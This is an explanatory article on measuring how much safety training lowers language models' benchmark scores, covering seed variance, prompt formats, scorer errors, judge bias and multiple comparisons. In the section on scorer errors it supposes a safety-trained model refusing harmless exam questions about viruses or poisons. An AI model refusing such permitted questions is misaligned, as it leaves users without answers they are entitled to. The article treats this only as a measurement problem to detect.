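Many researchers try to remove generation noise by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always produces the most probable next word. In theory, this method, called greedy decoding, gives the same output every time.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested the theory on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran the same questions under 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics card, two or four cards, and three batch sizes (the number of questions processed together). In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of each model's score across set-ups was between 0.83 and 1.59 points on MATH-500 and between 1.71 and 9.15 points on AIME 2024. In a 32-bit format, the standard deviation was at most 0.23 points on MATH-500 and rounded to zero on AIME.

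This variation comes from the rounding described earlier, which usually doesn't change the output. But in one of the paper's examples, the two leading candidates for the next word had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%, so a tiny rounding difference could reverse their order. A reasoning model may then write thousands of words that follow from the other choice. This is why the study's two reasoning models varied more than its two ordinary ones.

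For Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, the standard deviation on MATH-500 was 0.94 points. Two evaluations of the same model on different set-ups would typically differ by about 1.3 points. A research team that tested the original model on one machine and the safety-trained model on another could find a one-point drop from the change of machine alone. Kübler and colleagues saw the overall score move by at most 0.14 points in their reruns, but they pooled 25,282 questions, which gives changed answers far more chance to cancel out.

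Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that switching between two 16-bit formats changes outputs even on identical hardware. The easiest precaution is to evaluate both models with the same GPUs, number format and batch size, although rounding can still affect them differently. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with error bars, or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single greedy run.

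### How much do scores vary between training runs?

For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in the seed that set the initial weights. The standard deviation of the MMLU score between runs was 0.57 points, averaged over 21 stages of training.

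The 0.57-point standard deviation is hard to apply to a safety paper. The models averaged 25.86% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. Guessing on 14,042 questions has a standard deviation of 0.37 points, so much of the 0.57 could be luck. In a different format, where the model had to assign the text of the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, the average score rose to 37.47% and the standard deviation fell to 0.22 points. On GSM8K the standard deviation was 0.41 points, but the average score was only 4.10%. Safety fine-tuning also starts from a trained model, so its seeds don't set the initial weights as the seeds did here.

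More recent measurements on fine-tuned models range from a fraction of a point to several points. At the low end, *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports standard deviations over three runs of about 0.15 points on MMLU for an 8-billion-parameter model and about 0.22 points on GSM8K for a 14-billion-parameter model. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studied DPO, a method many safety researchers use to train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds with the same starting model.

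Other preference-training results are less reassuring. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, reports two seeds for each of two preference-training methods. Both SimPO runs scored 57.2%, while the KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3%. The SimPO runs still differed by two points on one of the six question lengths. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026; not the Yuan who studied rounding) found standard deviations of 2.28 and 1.56 points across eight DPO seeds on two 160-question tests.

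Part of the disagreement probably comes from test size, since each changed answer on a 160-question test moves the score by 0.6 points. The kind of test matters too. *PRISM* (2026) reports three post-training runs per method. Most standard deviations were below 0.6 points, but one reached 1.94 on AQuA, a test of algebra word problems. The average over all its benchmarks varied by at most 0.20 points within a method, so scores on one benchmark can vary a lot even when the average is stable.

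*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports a larger spread for a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The lowest-scoring run failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so the seed may have affected the model's formatting as much as its reasoning. The same could happen in safety training, which also changes how a model phrases its replies.

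There is little direct evidence on MMLU or GSM8K after safety training. Some papers on keeping models safe during fine-tuning report standard deviations for GSM8K. *GR-SAP* (2026) gives 0.32 points in one comparison, and *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) gives 0.0 to 0.6 points for ordinary fine-tuning with different amounts of harmful data. But in these papers GSM8K is the task the model is learning, not an ability it might lose. A "±" in a results table describes the method only if the researchers repeated the training, and the column looks the same if they repeated only the answers.

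A safety method's benefit can also vary. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that harmfulness scores differed between fine-tuning runs that used the same data and parameters but different seeds.

### The invented example with more than one run

Suppose that the seed standard deviation in the invented example is 0.8 points. This is an assumption within the range above, and a single run can't confirm it. The standard error for one run then combines the seed with the 0.27 points from the paired comparison:

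$$\sqrt{0.27^2 + 0.80^2} = 0.84 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% margin is about 1.65 points, so the interval for the drop in accuracy caused by the method runs from −0.45 to 2.85 points. The interval for this checkpoint, 0.67 to 1.72 points, excludes zero. The checkpoint has therefore clearly lost some accuracy, but the method might cause no drop or a drop of nearly three points. The seed contributes 90% of the variance, so even unlimited MMLU questions would only reduce the margin from 1.65 to 1.57 points.

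The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed seed standard deviation. At 0.15 points, like the lowest MMLU figure above, the margin would be 0.60 points, hardly wider than for the checkpoint alone. At 1.8 points, the margin would be about 3.6 points.

A team that trains several times can estimate the standard deviation instead of assuming it. It then has to replace the 1.96 in the interval with a larger number from Student's t distribution to account for the uncertainty in that estimate. If the average drop is still 1.2 points and the runs have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the seed-only intervals are as follows.

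| Training runs | Multiplier | Margin (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 1.99 | −0.79 to 3.19 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.99 | 0.21 to 2.19 |
| 8 | 2.36 | 0.67 | 0.53 to 1.87 |

Three runs give a wider interval than one. The single-run margin of 1.65 points treated the spread of 0.8 points as known. If it were known, three runs would give a seed-only margin of 0.91 points. Most of the extra width comes from having to estimate the spread, and an estimate from three runs is very imprecise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that their estimated spread of 4.4 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. Going from three runs to five halves the margin, mainly because the estimate of the spread is more precise.

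These intervals are for the average drop on MMLU's existing questions. To also cover other questions of the same kind, they must include the item error again, which has a margin of at most 0.52 points on its own. Independent errors combine as squares, so the margin with eight runs would grow from 0.67 to at most about 0.85 points.

The t interval also assumes that results across seeds are roughly normally distributed. Two Greek runs near 76 and one at 68.7 look more like training that usually works and occasionally fails. If one training run in ten failed badly, a team that trained five times would have a 59% chance of seeing no failures, in which case its interval would be far too narrow. A developer can discard a failed run and train again, but picking the best run introduces its own bias.

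### When the original model needs repeating too

So far we have treated the original model as fixed. This is right if the model is already released and the claim is about how much the method lowers that model's scores, because someone who wants a safer Llama-3.1 8B Instruct will apply the method to the released model.

Even when the original model is fixed, its score needs to be based on enough answers. If eight safety-training runs are compared with that one score, an unlucky set of answers from the original model shifts all eight drops by the same amount, and the spread between runs doesn't reveal the error. On GSM8K, with an accuracy of 70% and one answer per question, the standard error from this source is about 0.9 points by Wang's rule.

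The original model also needs retraining if the study includes the training that produced it, as when researchers filter the pretraining text or compare instruction tuning with and without safety examples. Both models' scores then vary with the seed. With five runs of each model and a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the margin is 1.17 points, compared with 0.99 for a fixed original. Using the same seeds for both models can narrow the margin, but only if a given seed tends to raise or lower both scores together.

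A claim that a method barely lowers benchmark scores for language models in general needs tests on several starting models, however many fine-tuning seeds are run on one of them. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) took models from 43 pretraining seeds and fine-tuned each ten times. Differences between the starting models accounted for about 74% of the variance in how well the fine-tuned models generalised.

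### Was it the safety content?

Any further training can change a model's benchmark score, so a change after safety training may not come from the safety examples. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports MMLU scores before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning designed to preserve safety. Across nine combinations of model and training data, ordinary fine-tuning changed MMLU by between −0.4 and +1.3 points. The safety-preserving version always scored within 0.2 points of ordinary fine-tuning. In one case the original model scored 61.5% and both fine-tuned models scored 62.8%. Comparing only the original and safety-preserving models would wrongly credit the safety method with that 1.3-point gain and, in another case, wrongly blame it for a 0.4-point loss.

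To separate the two effects, researchers need a control run that trains the original model further on harmless data, with the same number and length of examples, learning rate and seeds as the safety training. If the safety data pairs harmful requests with refusals, the control data would pair ordinary requests with helpful answers. The drop caused by the safety content is the control model's score minus the safety-trained model's score.

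Suppose the control runs in the invented example average 69.1%. Of the 1.2-point drop from 70.0% to 68.8%, 0.9 points would come from further training itself and 0.3 from the safety content. But with five runs of each kind, the margin on that 0.3 is still 1.17 points, so the experiment could not show that the safety content had any effect.

Real experiments can be more precise than this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of rewarding a small coding model during training. The tasks, seeds, settings and amount of computing were identical, and only the tests that decided the reward differed. With five runs on each side, the gap on new tasks was 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The experiment was not about safety, but the same design would work for safety experiments.

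Harmless data that resembles exam questions may raise the control model's MMLU score and make the safety content look more harmful than it is. If the harmless data is very different in style from the safety data, the comparison again mixes two effects, this time those of content and style. A developer who only wants to know how much the whole procedure lowers the score doesn't need a control, because users will experience the full 1.2-point drop whatever caused it.

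### The objection that repeated runs cost too much

Researchers often report a single run because more would be too expensive. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) describes repeating every configuration of its larger models as "prohibitively expensive". It reports results from a smaller model, with 125 million parameters, trained on three seeds per method. The standard deviation of that model's error measure was at most 0.006, while the gaps that mattered were 0.018 and 0.032. This is a sensible compromise if the spread in the small model resembles that of the larger ones.

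*dFlowGRPO* (2026) also cites the cost of training and repeats the evaluation with two more seeds. This is worth doing, but it measures only generation noise, because re-evaluating one checkpoint can't show how a second training run would have turned out.

The objection is strong for pretraining but weaker for safety fine-tuning, which usually needs a small fraction of the computing. Skipping the repeats can also waste time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent several weeks building five more training corpora to try to fix disappointing scores. When they retrained one configuration with other seeds, the scores differed by more than any of the effects they had been interpreting, and five conclusions they had already written down no longer held. They argue that this check should come first. But they calculate that a reliable test of their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per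 method, which was more than they had the resources for.

Teams testing several variants of a method can pool the runs to estimate the spread between them. If three variants have three runs each and similar spreads, a pooled standard deviation of 0.8 points reduces the margin for each variant from 1.99 to 1.13 points without any extra training. The spreads aren't always similar. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) trained several variants on three seeds each and tested them on 128 tasks, and the standard deviation was 0.5 points for one variant and 8.6 for another. With so few runs, it is hard to know whether such a difference is due to chance. A team with money for nine runs will often learn more by using most of them on the variant it intends to recommend.

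If researchers cannot do a second training run, they can still report the paired interval and limit the claim to their checkpoint. That claim is the one that matters to a company about to release that checkpoint. Other developers, who would have to train their own, need an estimate of the seed variance, even if it comes from a smaller model.

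## Changing the prompt format and checking the scorer

All the intervals so far come from one prompt and one scoring program. The 14,042 questions in the invented example can stay exactly the same while researchers change almost everything around them:

- the wording of the instruction, including its spacing and punctuation
- the order of the four options, and whether their labels are letters, numbers or symbols
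- the number of worked examples (questions with their answers) that come before the real question
- the chat template, a set of markers that show a conversational model where each speaker's turn begins and ends
- the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation
- the way the model answers, which may be a written reply or only the probabilities that it gives to the options
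- the extraction rule, which picks the final answer out of a written reply

A different prompt can change what the model does. A different extraction rule changes only what the researchers count as correct.

### How far a format can move a score

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the effect of layout by varying capital letters, spaces, separators and list numbering while keeping the words the same. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks with models such as LLaMA-2. The median gap between a task's best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76. On one task, replacing the space after the words "passage" and "answer" with a colon raised accuracy from 33.2% to 61.2%.

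The gap between the best and worst formats can only grow as researchers try more of them, so it makes the problem look worse than a standard deviation would. In a separate test with 500 formats, LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4 points on the median task, which is still much larger than a one- or two-point drop.

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) studied how such choices affect the ranking of 11 models on MMLU. Some models moved by up to eight places when the researchers changed the order of the answer options, their labels, or the scoring method (for example, comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts instead of the letters). Rewording the prompt, by leaving the subject's name out of the instruction or ending with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", hardly changed the ranking.

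These models are old, and Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the variation came from rigid scoring. They tried 12 prompt templates on seven somewhat newer models. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when it was scored by comparing the probabilities of the options. This fell to 0.5 points when the model wrote out its answer and another language model checked it against the key. With this second method, most of the seven models had standard deviations between about 0.4 and 1.1 points.

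The comparison changes both how questions are answered and how answers are marked, so it can't show how much each contributed. The results on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, suggest that marking matters, because a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable there as the language model scorer. But even a variation of 0.4 to 1.1 points is large when checking for a one-point drop. An average can also stay steady while individual answers change. When people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, only 52% of the questions had the same result under all 12 templates.

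Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found larger effects on recent models. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, without changing their meaning, and recorded the loss from the most damaging change of each type. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.38 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 5.66 points. Padding the prompt with characters such as spaces and quotation marks lowered GPT-5's score by only 0.77 points, but Llama 3.1 8B's by 21.61 points. These figures include some generation noise, because each model answered each version once, and picking the most damaging change inflates them. These two effects are unlikely to explain the paraphrasing gap of more than five points between Claude and GPT-5, averaged over six benchmarks.

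Larger models' scores do not necessarily vary less across prompts. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions per benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between a model's best and worst scores across four prompts ranged from 1.4 to 26.0 points, and the models with the smallest and largest gaps each had about 7 billion parameters.

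### Format effects that cancel and format effects that don't

A format that makes MMLU three points harder for both models doesn't change the drop at all. To see this, write the score of model $m$ in format $f$ as

$$\text{score}_{m,f} = A_m + C_f + D_{m,f},$$

where $A_m$ is the model's average over formats, $C_f$ is the effect that the format has on both models, and $D_{m,f}$ is whatever is peculiar to this model in this format. Subtracting gives

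$$\text{drop}_f = (A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}) + (D_{\text{before},f} - D_{\text{after},f}).$$

The shared effect $C_f$ cancels out. In *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish benchmarks, the models' average score on one reading test ranged from about 37% to 57% depending on the prompt. That 20-point swing would not undermine a claim about a one-point drop if every model's score moved by the same amount.

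Alzahrani and colleagues' data include a case where the effects nearly cancel and one where they don't. They moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to the same position, first A, then B, C and D, and tested Llama-2 models before and after chat tuning. Chat tuning isn't only safety training, but the comparison is of the same kind. The drops in this table are calculated from their reported scores.

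| Position of the correct answer | 13B before | 13B after | 13B drop | 70B before | 70B after | 70B drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in MMLU | 52.08 | 53.12 | −1.04 | 65.44 | 61.11 | 4.33 |
| Always A | 35.82 | 36.73 | −0.91 | 56.47 | 41.78 | 14.69 |
| Always B | 57.24 | 56.72 | 0.52 | 67.38 | 62.24 | 5.14 |
| Always C | 68.65 | 71.81 | −3.16 | 69.92 | 75.07 | −5.15 |
| Always D | 44.08 | 42.63 | 1.45 | 66.47 | 57.71 | 8.76 |

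The 13-billion-parameter model's scores vary by more than 30 points, but its drop stays between −3.16 and 1.45 points because both versions favour C and avoid A to about the same degree. The original 70-billion-parameter model's scores vary by only about 13 points, but chat tuning strengthened its preference for C, so its score change could be anything from a 15-point loss to a 5-point gain.

MMLU's correct answers are spread over all four letters, which averages out much of this. The larger model's four drops average 5.86 points, compared with a drop of 4.33 with the original order. The remaining 1.5-point difference is still bigger than the whole drop in the invented example.

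The drop varies less between formats when the two models' scores are more strongly correlated across formats. The earlier formula for computing a paired standard error from a correlation works here, with standard deviations across formats in place of the standard errors. If each model's score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard deviation of the drop is 0.9 points with a correlation of 0.9, 2 points with a correlation of 0.5, and 2.8 points with no correlation.

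Sclar and colleagues found that performance across formats correlated only weakly between models, and that changing the format could reverse a comparison. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in another format about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, McNemar's test was significant in both directions, so each model really was better in one of the formats. A model and its safety-trained descendant should have more in common than two models of different sizes, but the Llama-2 table is a reason not to assume this.

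### Measuring the format variance of a drop

The remedy is to compute the drop in several formats, always using the same format for both models. Suppose that eight formats give these drops in the invented example: −1.0, −0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2, 2.0, 2.6 and 3.6 points. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 1.5. With eight values the t multiplier is again 2.36, so the 95% margin is

$$2.36 \times \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{8}} = 1.25 \text{ points},$$

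and the interval runs from −0.05 to 2.45. The paired interval for a single format was 0.67 to 1.72 points, which clearly excluded zero. A researcher who happened to use the second format would have reported a small gain, and one who used the eighth would have reported a drop of 3.6 points.

This interval still treats the questions as fixed. Including the item error, which has a margin of at most 0.52 points, widens the interval's margin from 1.25 points to at most about 1.36.

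Each format can be tested on a different random eighth of the questions, about 1,755, so the whole experiment takes no more computation than one ordinary evaluation of each model. Each of the eight drops then has a standard error of about 0.75 points from the choice of questions, which raises their expected standard deviation from 1.5 to about 1.7 points. The resulting margin of error is about 1.4 points, which already includes the error from the choice of questions. When format variance dominates, splitting the questions this way loses almost no precision, so there is little reason to use only one format.

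The eight drops all come from the same two checkpoints, so the interval doesn't cover seed variance. A team with several training runs can test each one in several formats. If a format gives an unusually large drop in every run, the team learns something about the method, not just about one checkpoint.

Researchers shouldn't always treat formats as a sample. A company that deploys its model with one fixed system prompt and chat template should test that setup, because performance with others is irrelevant to its users. But a paper that claims a method barely lowers scores for anyone who adopts it should treat formats as a sample, because adopters may use different ones. The interval still covers only formats like those tested. Testing eight ways of punctuating "Question" reveals little about how the model would do without a chat template. Researchers should also choose the formats before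 seeing the results.

If the original model never learned a chat template, testing both models with one may put the original at a disadvantage, while testing both without one may do the same to the safety-trained model. The best option is to report the drop in score both with and without the template.

Researchers should keep the per-item results for each format as well as the averages. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) distinguishes variation in average scores between templates from variation in the result for a single question, which can be large even when the averages agree. It also notes that a question the model always gets wrong adds no variance and makes the model look steadier than it is. By the same logic, a safety-trained model that refuses a question in every format would look perfectly robust there.

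There is less evidence about how prompt format affects scores in safety evaluations than in general benchmarks. Ulurmak and Kurban call format sensitivity in safety evaluations "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect". They ask authors to publish at least the exact template, the decoding settings, the policy on item order, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining them.

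### When the scorer misreads the new model

A scorer built for the original model's style of reply can record a loss that never happened.

Karmakar and Chatterjee show how large such an error can be. Their scorer for ARC-Challenge took the first character of the reply as the answer. Across four ordinary prompts, their five main models averaged 79.6%. With a fifth prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, the average fell to 14.2%, below the 25% that guessing would give. The replies to this prompt opened with words such as "Let" or "First", so the scorer marked them wrong whatever answer came later. When Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is", the average rose to 75.5%. When they instead added "Final answer:" to each reply and had the model produce one more letter, the average was 80.8%.

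A safety-trained model could trigger the same failure in several ways:

- It refuses a harmless exam question about viruses or poisons.
- It opens with a caution instead of a letter.
- It writes "the second option" where it used to write "B".
- It writes longer replies and reaches the length limit before giving an answer.

The length limit affected one of Karmakar and Chatterjee's models, Qwen-2.5-7B, which sometimes repeated itself until it reached 256 tokens. This interfered with the search for an answer phrase. The model scored 71.0% with that search and 89.6% when it had to produce a letter after the same reasoning.

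Scoring errors can also hide a real loss. When a program only compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D, the model cannot refuse, so its MMLU score may stay the same even if it would refuse hundreds of those questions in conversation. Training can also teach a model to state its answers more clearly. Sclar and colleagues found that when they matched the start of the reply against the answer, accuracy correlated with the share of replies that named any valid option, at between 0.64 and 0.76 for the LLaMA-2 models and above 0.93 for the Falcon models. If the original model often failed to name an option and the safety-trained one rarely does, the extra readable answers could offset a loss of knowledge.

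These are biases, so more questions don't remove them. The intervals for Karmakar and Chatterjee's false collapse excluded zero for every model.

### Three checks

The easiest check is to count refusals and unreadable answers separately for both models. In the invented example, suppose the 786 losses and 618 gains break down as follows. The table shows the safety-trained model's responses for the losses and the original model's responses for the gains.

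| Why the answer counted as wrong | Losses | Gains | Net loss | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0.64 |
| No answer that the scorer could find | 60 | 25 | 35 | 0.25 |
| Wrong option | 636 | 593 | 43 | 0.31 |
| **Total** | **786** | **618** | **168** | **1.20** |

More than half of the drop now comes from refusals. Refusals make the model less useful, but they aren't a sign of lost knowledge. A developer might fix them by adding harmless questions on sensitive topics to the training data. The 0.25 points from unreadable answers may be purely a scoring error. Only 0.31 points come from wrong options, with a paired interval of about −0.18 to 0.80 points, so the evidence that the model chooses worse answers is weak.

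The paper should still report the full drop, with the breakdown beside it. Deleting the refused questions and recomputing each model's accuracy would be wrong, because the two models would then be scored on different questions, and the refused ones may be easier or harder than the rest.

The next check is to read a sample of the changed answers, ideally without knowing which model wrote them. The sample has to include gains as well as losses, because correcting only the losses understates how much a safety method lowers the score. Suppose a researcher finds that the scorer was wrong about 20% of the losses and corrects only those. The drop shrinks from 168 questions to about 11. But if the scorer also misread the original model's answers in 10% of the gains, the corrected drop is about 73 questions, or 0.5 points.

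The last check is to save the full replies and score them again with a second extraction rule, applied to both models. If the drop barely changes, the choice of rule probably doesn't matter. Two rules can give very different scores. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the extraction filter, and one model's GSM8K accuracy went from 23.2% to 56.6%. On one of Yuan's tasks, strict matching gave 61.6% and corrected scoring gave 98.8%. Neither rule has to be perfect, since missing 2% of correct answers from both models does little harm. But if a rule misses 1% from one model and 2% from the other, it produces a false drop of nearly a point.

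### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the benchmark's answer key are less of a problem, because the same key is used to score both models. Suppose that 5% of MMLU's answers are wrong at random, and that a model which misses a question is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options. A model with a true accuracy of 70.0% would score 67.0%, because it loses credit for its correct answers to the faulty questions and gains credit for a few wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 68.8% would score 65.9%. Both scores are about three points too low, but the drop between them only shrinks from 1.20 points to 1.12.

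Errors in the answer key cancel less fully between the two models' scores if they cluster in subjects that safety training affects. They can also create a false drop if the original model had memorised a wrong answer from the key and the new model gives the right one.

### Utility scores from a judge model

On MT-Bench and later tests of open-ended conversation, a second language model (the judge) grades the replies. Even with a perfect judge, a 0.1-point fall in the average grade over MT-Bench's 80 questions means little. If the difference between the two models' grades has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across questions, the 95% margin of error is ±0.33 points.

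A biased judge adds an error that this margin doesn't include. Judges tend to favour longer replies, and safety training may well change their length. A model could get higher grades for less useful answers if it adds careful explanations, or lower grades for equally good answers if it becomes terse.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a simulated example in which an LLM judge's length bias hides a real improvement. A new system prompt made the replies shorter and better by about 1.5 points out of 25. The judge's grades for 60 pairs of replies showed a change of −0.08 points, with an interval of −1.15 to 0.98. The judge agreed closely with human grades overall, so an ordinary check of its quality would not have revealed the bias.

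In Arawjo's other example, judge models produced a false finding on real essays by students learning English. Six models graded 860 essays on four topics, and their average grades differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), but the grades from trained human raters did not (p = 0.47). The judges had graded one topic too generously and another slightly too harshly, even though their agreement with the humans on a sample of 120 essays was 0.66, a level researchers conventionally call "substantial" (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

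High agreement therefore does little to prevent false findings. In Arawjo's simulations with 1-to-5 grades, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90. This is probably because a judge with little random error but a consistent bias gives precise estimates of the wrong quantity.

The correction that Arawjo recommends, *prediction-powered inference*, uses human grades for a random sample of the questions to estimate the judge's bias. In its simplest form, for a drop, it is

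$$\text{corrected drop} = \text{judge's drop on all questions} + \text{average of (human drop} - \text{judge's drop) on the sample}.$$

Suppose a judge's scores drop by 0.1 grades on the full test. On the sample that people also graded, the human scores drop by 0.3 and the judge's don't drop at all. The correction adds that 0.3 difference, so the corrected drop is 0.4 grades. Its interval must also include the uncertainty of the correction, which is estimated from the much smaller human sample. For the essays, the corrected p-value was 0.31, so the false finding was no longer significant. Neither of Arawjo's examples involves a safety-trained model, but the method doesn't require researchers to know what the judge's bias is.

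How much the judge adds depends on its squared correlation $\rho^2$ with human grades. If people grade $N_{\text{lab}}$ of $N$ questions, the combined result is about as precise as

$$\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N\right)}$$

human grades alone. With $\rho^2 = 0.6$, grading 50 of 1,000 questions by hand is worth about 116 human grades. On MT-Bench, grading 30 of the 80 questions is worth only 48. A safety team could have people grade all 80 replies from both models in a few days and would then not need the judge at all. For larger tests, Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-graded questions per model. They have to be the same questions for both models, chosen at random, and none of them may have been used to tune the judge.

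## Judging several benchmarks and several versions of a method together

Safety papers usually report several benchmarks, and a team has often trained several versions of its method before choosing one to publish. Each extra benchmark or version makes it more likely that at least one drop will be unusually large or small by chance.

### False alarms among many benchmarks

Suppose that a safety method causes no loss at all. A team tests it on ten unrelated benchmarks, with a one-sided test at the 5% level on each. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that at least one benchmark shows a "significant" drop is

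$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40.$$

The Bonferroni correction, one of several for multiple tests, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a drop counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.005. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms across all the tests at 5% or less.

Holm's correction gives the same guarantee but finds more real drops. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

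The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure gives a weaker guarantee, that on average at most 5% of the drops it declares significant are false alarms. It compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 0.05/10, the next with 2 × 0.05/10, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold and declares that drop significant, along with every drop that has a smaller p-value.

Here are the five smallest of ten invented p-values, with the limit that each correction sets. The other five p-values are all above 0.1.

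| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 0.0050 (passes) | 0.0050 (passes) | 0.005 (passes) |
| 0.0054 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 (passes) | 0.010 (passes) |
| 0.0120 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 (passes) |
| 0.0190 | 0.0050 | stopped | 0.020 (passes) |
| 0.0400 | 0.0050 | stopped | 0.025 |

Without any correction all five drops would be significant. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps four of them, Holm two and Bonferroni one.

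In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) fine-tuned four models on Arabic poetry, proverbs or cultural knowledge and tested them on three benchmarks of 150 to 198 questions, using three random orders of the answer options. Of 72 exact McNemar tests, which compare the number of correct answers lost with the number gained, five had p-values below 0.05, three for losses and two for gains. Chance alone would produce about 3.6 such results, and if the tests were independent, it would produce five or more 29% of the time. The smallest p-value was 0.008, far above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0007.

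The figure of 3.6 is probably a little too high, because an exact test can't reach the 5% level when very few answers change. But Attia and colleagues were right not to rely on the five results. They based their main claims on averages over the four models, where one of eight effects was significant. Training on poetry raised idiom scores by 2.33 points (p = 0.021). That effect wouldn't be significant after a Bonferroni correction either, since the threshold for eight tests is 0.006.

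### Corrections and the claim of no loss

A correction for multiple comparisons makes false findings of a loss less likely, but it also makes real losses harder to detect. On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, with 10% churn, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a true loss of 2.2 points about 80% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for ten benchmarks, the test would detect the same loss slightly less than half the time.

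Correcting for multiple comparisons helps an author who hopes to report no significant drop. If the p-value on GSM8K is 0.02 and the author adds two benchmarks with larger p-values, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017. The paper can then truthfully report that no drop was significant after correction, even though the evidence of a drop on GSM8K has not changed.

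The burden of proof should fall on whoever makes the claim. A critic who checks ten benchmarks and reports a drop on one should correct for having made ten comparisons. An author who claims that a method barely lowers benchmark scores has to show that any loss is small, and a corrected p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that.

An author who corrects the p-values should correct the intervals too. In the invented example, allowing for ten benchmarks means using 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.96, which widens the interval for the 1.2-point drop from 0.67–1.72 to 0.45–1.94 points. The lower end moves toward zero, which helps the author, but the largest plausible loss rises from 1.72 to 1.94 points.

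A team that tests several benchmarks gets more false alarms than a team that tests one, but it can resolve them fairly easily by retesting the flagged benchmarks with new questions or new training runs. If the team misses a real loss, that loss affects everyone who adopts the method.

A better claim for a safety paper is that the loss on every benchmark is smaller than that benchmark's margin, which is the largest loss the team declared acceptable in advance. The team tests each benchmark at the 5% level and makes the claim only if all of them pass.

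This all-must-pass rule needs no correction. The claim is false only if the true loss on at least one benchmark equals or exceeds its margin. The team would then make the false claim only if that benchmark passed by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other nine benchmarks can't increase this risk, because a failure on any of them would only prevent the claim.

Even if a method is harmless and each of ten independent tests has a 90% chance of confirming it, all ten will pass only 35% of the time. For a 90% chance overall, each test needs a chance of about 99%. Adding benchmarks therefore makes it harder to show that a method is harmless, whereas under a Bonferroni correction it makes it easier to report "no significant drop". The team has to fix the list of benchmarks beforehand, because dropping one that failed would defeat the purpose of requiring them all to pass.

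### What an average hides

Many papers summarise their benchmark results with an average. If five benchmarks are unchanged and one falls by six points, the average drop is one point. A developer who needs the ability measured by the sixth benchmark would want to know about the six-point drop.

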